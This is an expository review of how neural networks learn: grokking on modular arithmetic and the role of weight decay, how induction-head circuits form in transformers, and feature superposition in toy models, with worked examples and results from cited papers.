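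The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from training lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With larger shares of the table, training and test accuracy rose nearly together. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks never generalised within the step limit, even when trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a circle, but they did not work out the algorithm.

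Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. It used only five of the 56 possible frequencies. Its first layer turned each number into sines and cosines at these frequencies, and later layers multiplied them using the identity

cos(ω(x + y)) = cos(ωx)cos(ωy) − sin(ωx)sin(ωy)

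The output layer then computed cos(ω(x + y − j)) for each answer j and summed these values across the frequencies ω. In each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for most of the activity.

Ablations supported this reading. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while keeping only the components at these frequencies reduced it by 70%, so the other components had been slightly harming performance. When Nanda and colleagues removed only the ten directions in the neuron layer that carry the sines and cosines of x + y, the loss rose from nearly zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

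### Progress measures

Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, so they could look for traces of it at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the ordinary loss is flat. Restricted loss is the loss with only the five key frequencies left in the output, and it measures how well the unfinished circuit works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed from the output. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

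The two measures divide the run into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training data without using the key frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Between 9,400 and 14,000, the test loss suddenly dropped as the network lost its memorised component. So the circuit had largely formed before test accuracy improved, just as the weights on the relevant bits grow during the plateau in parity learning.

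Progress measures like these depend on the final network's frequencies, so nobody can compute them while waiting to see whether a run will generalise. Nanda and colleagues add that they could not predict when the drop would come.

He et al. tracked a two-layer network trained on 75% of the pairs for p = 23 and found a different sequence. Test accuracy was already about 70% at the end of memorisation, because the network uses the same weights for both inputs, so it gives x + y and y + x the same answer, and about 72% of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set. It failed completely on pairs it had seen in neither order, so it had not really generalised. The network memorised the training set in two stages. Within about 1,000 steps it learned the pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero. It learned those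 remaining pairs afterwards.

In the second stage, each neuron's leading frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, the gradient of the loss was tiny and weight decay dominated. The weights shrank, and the last test errors slowly disappeared.

The two accounts differ on what a memorising network contains. Nanda and colleagues describe the memorised solution as separate from the Fourier circuit, and find that the total size of the weights falls while the circuit forms. In He and colleagues' network, the neurons were already partly tuned to single frequencies when memorisation ended, so the memorised solution was a noisy version of the final one, and the weights kept growing as test accuracy improved. The experiments used different architectures and different shares of the data, and either difference could explain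 the disagreement. A network trained on three quarters of the addition table gets a fairly clear signal about the frequencies even while it is only fitting its training pairs.

### How much depends on weight decay

Weight decay was important in both experiments, and its strength strongly affects the delay. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) shows this effect clearly in networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together. The table gives the paper's figures for the average number of steps before test accuracy on addition reached 90%.

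| Weight decay | Steps to generalise | Weight decay × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0 | never | – |

The product in the last column is nearly constant from 0.1 to 0.5, so the delay is roughly the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights by a fixed factor. This suggests that the length of the delay depends on how long it takes to remove the memorised part.

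Too much weight decay can prevent grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a model with 12,000 parameters on 80% of the table for addition modulo 10. The model grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% with weight decay of 0.1 and in none with 1.0. The best value also varies widely between set-ups. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found it to be 0.001 for a multilayer perceptron trained with stochastic gradient descent and 5.0 for a transformer trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

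The equations of Wang and colleagues offer a reason for the upper limit. If a frequency's three components (two incoming and one outgoing) are aligned and have equal size s, then

ds/dt = Cs² − λs

where λ is the weight decay and C depends on the data and the activation function. The frequency grows only if s exceeds λ/C, and otherwise it decays to nothing. A moderate λ removes weak frequencies and leaves the strong ones, and a large one removes them all. In their experiments with p = 113, a tenth of the training labels were random. Without weight decay the network memorised everything, including the random labels, and got none of the test pairs right. At 0.0001 it generalised and still remembered the random labels, at 0.0005 it generalised and ignored them, and at 0.001 it learned nothing.

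### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularisation. But the famous division run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, according to their appendix. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that such results vary partly because of rounding error.

Once a network gets every training pair right, it can reduce the loss further by scaling up its scores, which doesn't improve any answer. In the earlier example, 26% larger weights raised the probability from 85% to 99.3%. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation the gradient points mostly in the direction of this scaling. The correct answer's score pulls ahead until it exceeds the others by about 16. The others then contribute less than about a ten-millionth of the softmax sum, which is too small to change the result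 in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed loss and the gradient for the correct answer both become exactly zero, and learning stops.

They tested this explanation by changing the arithmetic. With 64-bit numbers, networks that had begun to generalise got further before they stalled. Replacing the exponentials in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly let networks grok without weight decay on modular addition and sparse parity, where they had previously stayed at chance. The weights grew substantially during these runs. Removing the part of each gradient step that only scales the weights eliminated the delay. One transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps.

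Weight decay therefore isn't necessary for grokking. It helps so reliably in ordinary training because it counteracts the scaling, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. With more training data, memorising takes longer and the rounding problem occurs later, so some networks generalise before it stops them. Generalisation reached without weight decay may also be less stable. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a multilayer perceptron that grokked without weight decay and later stopped generalising, while an otherwise identical run with a little weight decay continued to generalise.

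### Which explanation fits

The best-known explanation of grokking is a competition between two circuits. A memorising circuit forms quickly but needs large weights, while a generalising circuit forms slowly but produces the same scores with smaller weights. Weight decay gradually shifts the network from the first to the second. Barez and colleagues credit this account to Varma and colleagues (2023) and report that it correctly predicted two new effects, ungrokking and semi-grokking. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. In semi-grokking, a network trained on close to the critical amount of data generalises late and only partly. Such predictions are rare in this field, and they are the strongest evidence for the account.

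Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute grokking mainly to the total size of the weights. They argue that the training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but the test loss is low only in an intermediate range. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits its training data at once but generalises only after weight decay brings the weights into that range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules and removed it from algorithmic tasks. Experiments by Prieto and colleagues show that the weights need not shrink for a network to generalise, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

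In a third account, grokking is a move from the lazy regime, where the network fits its training examples with nearly fixed features, to the rich regime, where it learns useful ones. Prieto and colleagues credit this idea to Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) and Lyu and colleagues (2024). It explains why shallow networks trained on squared error can grok without weight decay. Squared error penalises scores that are too high, so these networks cannot keep reducing their loss by scaling up their scores. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in these settings. The account also fits poorly with He and colleagues' run, where the features had already changed a great deal by the end of memorisation.

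Margin maximisation concerns where training ends up. The margin is how far the correct answer's score exceeds those of its competitors. According to He and colleagues, Morwani and colleagues (2023) showed that networks that maximise the average margin for a given size of weights consist of single-frequency neurons, though this result uses a non-standard measure of size. He and colleagues add that while weights are small, minimising the usual cross-entropy loss is nearly the same as maximising the average margin, so training favours single frequencies from the first steps. The theory does not predict how long the delay will be.

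These explanations conflict less than they appear to. A circuit that produces high scores from small weights has a large margin for its size, so circuit competition and margin maximisation favour the same solutions for nearly the same reason. In networks where scaling the weights simply scales the output, gradient descent raises the margin relative to the weights even without weight decay, but very slowly, and rounding errors can stop it. The lazy-to-rich account describes one way a network can reach a memorised solution first. It is still unclear whether the memorised answers and the final algorithm come from two circuits, as in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, or from one circuit that becomes cleaner.

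### One task, several circuits

Networks solve modular addition in more than one way. In He and colleagues' network, the strength of each frequency depends on x − y. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, it barely depends on x − y, because the network multiplies sines and cosines to compute the wave for x + y directly. Zhong and colleagues (2023) named two such algorithms the clock and the pizza, and found that changing the architecture, training settings or random seed can change which algorithm a network learns.

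Even the same algorithm can occupy very different numbers of neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers on addition modulo 31. They measured circuit size from the outgoing weights of the first layer. If aᵢ is the total size of neuron i's outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

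(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

which is n if all are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. Ordinary training with Adam and weight decay gave about 154, with 84 neurons almost unused. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the layer received one of the same size, the number rose to 254. Both networks used the same Fourier algorithm, and test accuracy differed by only two percentage points, 99.8% against 97.6%.

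This happens through another competition under weight decay, in which a neuron stays in use only if its gradient is large compared with the pull towards zero. Ordinary training gives some neurons much larger gradients than others. Nearly all neurons were part of the circuit when the network first fitted its training pairs. The circuit then shrank to roughly 60% of the layer during the delay before generalisation and changed little afterwards.

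Networks that used all their neurons for addition were more robust when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. Networks that concentrated addition in fewer neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using the neurons that addition had left idle.

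## Induction heads: how a copying circuit forms in a transformer

A language model often receives names and phrases that never occurred in its training data, unlike a network that adds modulo 23, which has only 529 possible inputs. The language model can often predict how these names and phrases continue by copying from earlier in the same text. A circuit called an induction head does much of this copying. It combines two attention heads in different layers. Neither is much use for copying without the other, so it is not obvious how gradient descent begins to form either one.

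### Attention and the residual stream

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Every layer adds its results to the stream, where later layers can read them.

To move information between positions, an attention head multiplies the stream at each position by learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to position j is

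weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / sum of exp(qᵢ·kₘ) over all positions m up to i

apart from a constant scaling of the scores qᵢ·kⱼ. The head averages the values with these weights and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream at position i. Queries and keys therefore determine where a head reads, and values determine what it copies. If all its scores are zero, a head takes a plain average over every position up to its own.

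### Completing "A B … A"

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later occurs again. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The residual stream at B's position then contains information about both B and the A before it. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second A and compares it with keys built from this previous-token information. The key at B's position matches best, so the head copies B from there and raises B's score as the next token.

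The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Implementing it normally takes two layers, because without the first head, nothing at B's position indicates that A came before it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens repeated once. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and raises that token's score. The paper also reports signs of a different implementation in GPT-2, an early language model, in which an earlier head retrieves the position where the current token last appeared and a later head attends to the position after it.

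### The evidence from 2022

In-context learning is any improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the preceding text rather than from a change in the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it in 34 transformers during training, as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

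Induction heads formed in the same window of training, when the loss curve also had a bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. Predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel changed as expected from the circuit. Models got better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

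All of this is correlation. The same window might be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. So Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They gave each head a trainable mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's key, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier. In small models they also removed heads one at a time. In those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no ablations for their large models, and graded their evidence accordingly:

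| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The claim that induction heads account for "most" of in-context learning now looks too broad, because their contribution depends on how in-context learning is measured. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. In all three models tested, removing induction heads reduced the difference in loss between early and late tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. Removing function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot learning,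 where a prompt gives a few solved examples of a task.

### Two parts that need each other

An induction head needs predecessor records to match against, and those records don't help with copying until an induction head can use them. The gradient for each part is therefore small while the other is weak, as it is for the weights in a parity's product.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, show this by supplying one of the parts. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences with two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character to label. One of the two examples always belonged to the same class as the third character. When the labels changed from sequence to sequence, only the context could give the answer, and training got stuck on a long plateau. When they froze the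 second layer and the output weights at values from another network, which had trained on fixed labels, the rest of the network learned quickly.

Ordinary training starts without either half of the circuit, so a weak signal has to start the process. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) traces this signal in a model simple enough to analyse. The model receives a list of N item-label pairs followed by one of the items, and has to output that item's label. Items, labels and position codes are random vectors. The model has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output layer, and it stores each layer's results separately instead of adding them together.

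With vectors of length D, the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 if D = 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers, which they call pseudo-parameters, can describe training that starts from zero and uses gradients averaged over all possible data. Rotating all the items or labels leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average gradient has to share that symmetry. This confines gradient descent to a small part of what the network can express, as the symmetry between identical neurons does.

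Only three of the 19 numbers became large in the experiments, and these three make up an induction head. Training with the other 16 held at zero gave almost the same loss curve, with the loss falling slightly faster. The table gives the order in which the three grow.

| Pseudo-parameter | What it strengthens | Time to reach ½ |
|---|---|---|
| γ (first) | Copying the second head's result to the output | Proportional to N |
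| β (second) | Matching the final item with the predecessor records | Proportional to N² |
| α (last) | Attention from each label to the item before it | Proportional to N² |

The circuit forms from the output backwards. With zero weights, both heads take plain averages, and the second head's average over the context contains a little of the correct label. Copying that average to the output is slightly better than outputting nothing, so γ has a gradient from the start. With 50 pairs and perpendicular vectors of length 1, the best use of this average lowers the loss by only about 1%.

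Once γ has grown, β gets a gradient. The first head is still averaging over all earlier positions, so the record at the last label contains that label's item with a weight of only about 1/(2N), or 1% for 50 pairs. Changing β shifts the second head's attention in proportion to that weight. The label also initially receives only about 1/(2N) of the second head's attention, so the gradient for β is of order 1/N². Once β and γ have both grown, sharper predecessor records directly improve the answer, and α grows fast.

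The proof of this order applies to the three-parameter version under gradient flow, when the vectors are perpendicular and the question is always about the last pair. The predicted times matched simulations. Doubling the number of pairs makes the whole process take about four times as long.

### Context length in language models

In real language models, longer contexts have two opposite effects. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with many batch and context sizes and fitted the number of updates before induction heads appear:

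U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of texts in a batch and C is their length in tokens. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by 35% but raises the number of tokens by 30%. The formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. It also helps to explain why published estimates range from tens of millions of tokens to billions.

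The minimal model predicts that learning is slower with longer contexts, even when learning time is counted in updates. But each of its sequences has only one question to answer, and extra pairs only add distractions. A language model predicts every token, so a longer text gives it more predictions to learn from. Longer texts also contain more repeated phrases.

### Data that favour or prevent the circuit

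Induction heads don't form without enough repetition in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues found none with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of their text chunks contained a repeated pair of adjacent tokens. Raising that share made the heads stronger without significantly changing when they appeared. In further experiments with artificial data, whether the heads formed depended largely on how often pairs repeated and how reliably the same second token followed a repeated first token.

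*Patterning* (2026) describes a more targeted test, in which researchers changed how much particular tokens counted in the loss. When they suppressed the tokens that an induction head would predict, the heads almost entirely failed to form. Giving those tokens four times the normal weight made the heads appear sooner and score higher. The small models in this test often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

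Memorisation can also hold the circuit back. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extend the earlier analysis to text with fixed associations, such as "Alan" usually being followed by "Turing". A two-layer model can store such an association with a single additional pseudo-parameter, δ, which grew well before α, β and γ in their experiments. Examples that δ already answers have almost no error left and so contribute almost nothing to the circuit's gradient. Musat and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks to a fraction

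r + (1 − r) × v

of its former size, where r is the share of rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and v is the share of common tokens followed by something unusual. If r is 10% and v is 5%, the fraction is 14.5%, so the circuit gets about a seventh of the gradient it would get without memorisation. The result assumes a large vocabulary and a fully learned δ.

Bursts of repetition have the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs b times in a long context, the gradient is about b times as large. Natural language suits induction heads well because it has many rare words, and a rare word that occurs once in a document tends to occur again.

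### Several possible circuits in one network

An induction head can use any two attention heads in different layers. In a network with three layers and one head per layer, the circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained such networks from different initial weights, varying two of the matching strengths, to see which of these circuits would form.

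As one might expect, the circuit in layers 2 and 3 won when its own parts started out large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a stronger initial match between layers 1 and 2, which it doesn't use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need large initial values both for its own match and for the one between layers 2 and 3.

Musat and colleagues attribute this to the parts the circuits share. The two circuits that start in layer 1 use the same previous-token head, so growth in one helps the other, and the boundary between the regions where each wins is blurred. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses layer 2 for predecessor records and layer 3 for matching. It competes with both of the others, and its boundaries with them are sharp. A strong start for this circuit can therefore hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, allowing the one in layers 1 and 2 to win. Training curves from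 12 random seeds appear to support this account, though Musat and colleagues describe predicting the winner as complex. By contrast, the competing frequencies in modular addition don't help or hinder each other in this way early in training.

Larger models have many more possible pairs of heads. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that three training runs of a baseline model with 144 heads produced induction heads in 12 different places, with no overlap between runs. When the runs instead started from the body of a model already trained on English, induction heads formed in only four places, three of which were common to all runs.

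The heads that implement copying can also change during training while the model keeps its ability to copy. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters. The set of induction heads when the circuit first formed overlapped the final set by only about a third. Some of the early heads later attended mainly to the first token of a text, and removing them no longer affected copying. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token and remained necessary.

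### Tracing the circuit to training examples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training examples that build the circuit. They used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in one example's weight would alter a trained model. The usual target is the model's loss on a test example. Chen and colleagues replaced it with the score of a particular attention head and considered only that head's parameters:

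influence = −(gradient of the example's loss) × (inverse curvature of the loss) × (gradient of the head's score)

They computed this for every example in the part of training where induction heads appear, using Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, whose training data and checkpoints are public. The most influential examples were highly repetitive. Many were LaTeX or XML code, and one was almost entirely the string "Aczg" repeated.

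An influence score is only an estimate, so Chen and colleagues retrained the models to check it. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had hardly any effect. The models still ended up with similar induction head scores, so the influential examples mainly affect how fast the circuit forms.

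The most influential 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence, but they were spread evenly over the training period rather than clustered just before the heads appeared. Chen and colleagues also replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training, which also worked. In another run, they masked the gradients of a random 95% of the examples in the window, and the induction scores still rose substantially.

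From this they conclude that the circuit forms by steady accumulation until training reaches a critical number of tokens. The masking result supports steady accumulation better than it supports a critical number of tokens. A random 5% of the examples still pushes the weights in the right direction on average, but with more noise. If only the number of tokens mattered, the circuit should have needed about 20 times as many steps. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues suggests that a batch one twentieth the size needs about three times as many.

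In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads in these experiments. This is causal evidence from training, whereas Olsson and colleagues had removed heads from trained models. But as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, repetitive text could also strengthen other mechanisms that use context, so the changes in in-context learning could have another cause.

### What is sudden about it

The jump in a model's ability to copy repeated sequences is not just an artefact of measuring accuracy. Some apparent jumps in ability do come from the way researchers score a model. Accuracy, for instance, counts only the top prediction, so it doesn't change if the correct token rises from 50,257th place to second. Aoyama and colleagues compared accuracy on repeated sequences with the correct token's average rank. Accuracy rose slightly later, but the average rank also changed abruptly, as did the heads'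 attention and their direct effect on the output.

Part of it comes from softmax. Suppose a head can attend to 100 positions, and the score of the correct one rises steadily while the others stay at zero.

| Score of the correct position | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention it receives | 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% |

Most of the change in attention happens in the middle of this steady rise. The dependence between the parts adds to the effect, because α grows fast only once β and γ are in place. The minimal model therefore makes hidden progress during its plateau, much as networks do when learning parities.

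Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, argue that softmax attention changes abruptly in a stronger sense. They study only the first half of the circuit, using a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous token. Their Bayesian theory calculates which attention pattern is most probable after training on P sequences, without following the path that training takes. For softmax attention, plain averaging and copying are separate local maxima of this probability. As P increases, copying becomes more probable relative to averaging, and it overtakes averaging at about 300 sequences. The most probable pattern then jumps from averaging to copying, which physicists call a first-order phase transition.

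With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the network instead began to average over the context at around 100 sequences and then shifted gradually towards copying. Networks trained with Adam matched the theory closely for both kinds of attention.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying by softmax attention begins without any warning signal. But their transition depends on the amount of training data, and each point on their curves is a separately trained network, so their result doesn't rule out early signs in the weights during a single run. It is fair to call the changes in the attention pattern and the loss sudden, but the parameters grow much less suddenly, and special examples did not suddenly appear in the training data.

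### When in-context learning fades

Networks sometimes learn to use context first and memorise later, the reverse of the order in grokking. Singh and colleagues saw this when they gave each of their 12,800 character classes a permanent label, so that a network could predict the label from either the context or memory. They tested which it relied on by swapping the two labels in the context. Early in training the network followed the swapped labels, and by the end it gave the ones it had memorised. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

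The final strategy still used the context, because the network gave a memorised label reliably only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. The second-layer heads hardly changed during the switch and continued to find a label and copy it to the output. The first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead, so the second layer received each label without the character before it.

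Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different checkpoints. When they fixed the second layer at its final weights, the network behaved as it originally had at every checkpoint after the initial plateau. Fixing the first layer at an intermediate checkpoint kept the switch from progressing past that point.

Sharing the second layer also explains why in-context learning appeared at all. The slower memorising strategy helped build the heads that in-context learning needed, so in-context learning emerged faster when the task could also be solved another way. The strategies competed only for the first layer. If the memorising strategy had already fully formed, in-context learning never appeared.

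This account covers one circuit, but fading also happens without it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports fading in a one-layer transformer that never learns an induction head, and attributes it to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, so a network passes close to it on the way to fitting its training tasks exactly. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) summarises an explanation in which context gives better answers for rare classes until the network has seen enough examples to do better from memory. These accounts explain why networks eventually memorise, while Singh and colleagues explain how one network switches to memorising.

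If memorisation replaces in-context learning because it ends up more accurate, removing that advantage should make in-context learning last. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the matching character in the context identical to the one being classified, instead of a different drawing from the same class. In-context learning then persisted in their two-layer networks and showed no sign of fading in 12-layer networks, where it had started to decline without the change.

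## Storing more features than neurons

Features compete for space in a network, much as two strategies competed for the attention heads of one layer in the networks of Singh and colleagues. A hidden layer of 100 neurons has room for only 100 perpendicular directions, but a text can have thousands of properties worth representing. A network can represent more features than it has neurons through superposition, in which features have overlapping directions and interfere with each other to some extent. After 2022, many interpretability researchers thought superposition was the main reason single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. In 2026, several groups reported evidence against that explanation.

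### The 2022 toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show how superposition arises. It receives n numbers, compresses them into a smaller set of m hidden numbers, and tries to recover the originals:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each input number is one feature and is usually zero. Column i of W is the direction wᵢ that represents feature i in the hidden layer, and b contains one trainable constant per output. The loss is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by an importance the experimenter chooses.

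In the smallest case, two features share one hidden number. Suppose the network has no bias terms, and each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). With weights 1 and 0, the network stores only the first feature. Its second output is always 0, which is wrong by 1 whenever the second feature is on, so the expected squared error is p.

With weights 1 and −1, the network stores the two features in opposite directions. The hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

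| Input | Probability | Hidden number | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Storing both features causes errors only when both are on, so the expected error is 2p². This is lower than p, the expected error from storing one feature, whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.05, storing both reduces the expected error from 0.05 to 0.005.

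The ReLU makes it possible to store both features by turning the unwanted −1 on the inactive feature's output into 0. Without the ReLU, storing both would give a loss of 2p, which is worse than ignoring one of them.

The threshold also depends on how important each feature is. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, the expected loss is 0.1p when the network leaves that feature out and 1.1p² when it stores both. Storing both is then better only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. A feature that matters little therefore has to be rare before the benefit of storing it outweighs the interference it causes.

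Larger models show the same trade-off. One network in *Toy Models of Superposition* has two hidden dimensions for five features of decreasing importance. When the features are always on, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is off 80% of the time, it stores four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. The boundaries between these outcomes can be sharp, which Elhage and colleagues describe as a phase change.

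### How the features move apart

These comparisons give the cost of each arrangement, but training still has to reach it. If features come on only one at a time and are equally important, and there are no constants, gradient flow changes the direction of feature i at a rate proportional to

(1 − |wᵢ|²)wᵢ − sum over other features j of ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)wⱼ

The first part makes each direction grow until its length is 1. The second pushes feature i away from every feature less than 90 degrees from it. Beyond 90 degrees, the ReLU removes the interference, so the second part doesn't push the features apart.

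In the two-feature case, the result depends on the signs of the random starting weights. If the signs differ, neither feature affects how the other is learned. Each squared weight u then grows at a rate proportional to u(1 − u), so it follows the same S-curve as in a two-layer linear network, and training ends close to the good solution. The rate is also proportional to p, so rarer features take longer to learn.

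If both weights start with the same sign, the push acts along the same line as the growth. The features can't turn away from each other, and both weights end at 0.71. Activating either feature then gives an output of ½ for both. The expected error is p(1 − p), or 0.0475 at p = 0.05, almost ten times the error of the good solution. This is a local minimum, and about half of all random starts lead to it. The network can represent the better solution, but gradient descent can't reach it from there. With a second hidden dimension, the two directions can turn away from each other and this local minimum disappears.

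Storing more features in two dimensions produces plateaus. The table shows the average squared error when exactly one of five equally important features is on. Each feature's direction has length 1, and there are no constants.

| Arrangement | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features, three missing | 0.600 |
| Two opposite pairs, one missing | 0.200 |
| Pentagon | 0.191 |

Suppose training has arranged four features into two opposite pairs, and the fifth feature's vector w is still very small. It lies between two perpendicular neighbours, whose pushes add up to exactly −w and cancel its growth until they move. Once the features form a pentagon, trainable constants of −0.447 and a squared length of 1.447 for each vector reduce the error to zero as long as only one feature is on.

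Elhage and colleagues saw jumps of this kind in training. They measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself. This fraction is 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. In a run with many features, all the features ended up in opposite pairs, but some jumped between values during training, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did. Unlike the drops in deep linear networks, these can occur when the network rearranges features it already stores.

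### Storing features and computing with them

The toy network only has to reproduce its input, but a layer in a working network has to compute something new, so interference passes through the nonlinear function along with the signal. Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks can still share neurons between inputs when computing the absolute value, which normally takes two neurons per input because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When inputs were sparse, trained networks did share neurons, and handled more inputs than they could have with two neurons for each. The researchers found this only in certain limited cases, so it is much weaker evidence about real networks than the storage result.

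Superposition also makes the weights harder to interpret. If the directions of features A and B overlap by 0.1, a neuron that reads A with weight 1 also reads B with weight 0.1, even if B is irrelevant to the neuron's task. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these accidental connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, as opposed to explaining its answer to one prompt.

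### Why a feature might line up with a neuron

Rotating all the feature directions in the toy model's hidden layer together leaves every wᵢ·wⱼ unchanged, so the outputs and the loss stay the same. Because the starting weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, they are also equally likely to start at any rotation. The pentagon therefore ends up at an arbitrary angle, and each hidden number typically depends on all five features.

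In a real network's MLP layers, rotating the inputs to the hidden neurons changes what the network computes, because each neuron applies the activation function to its own input. Suppose two features produce the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to a pair of ReLU neurons, so each feature has its own neuron. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), and ReLU turns the first into (0.71, 0). The first neuron now responds equally to both features, and the two activation patterns are only 45 degrees apart. Gradient descent can therefore favour one rotation over another. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis.

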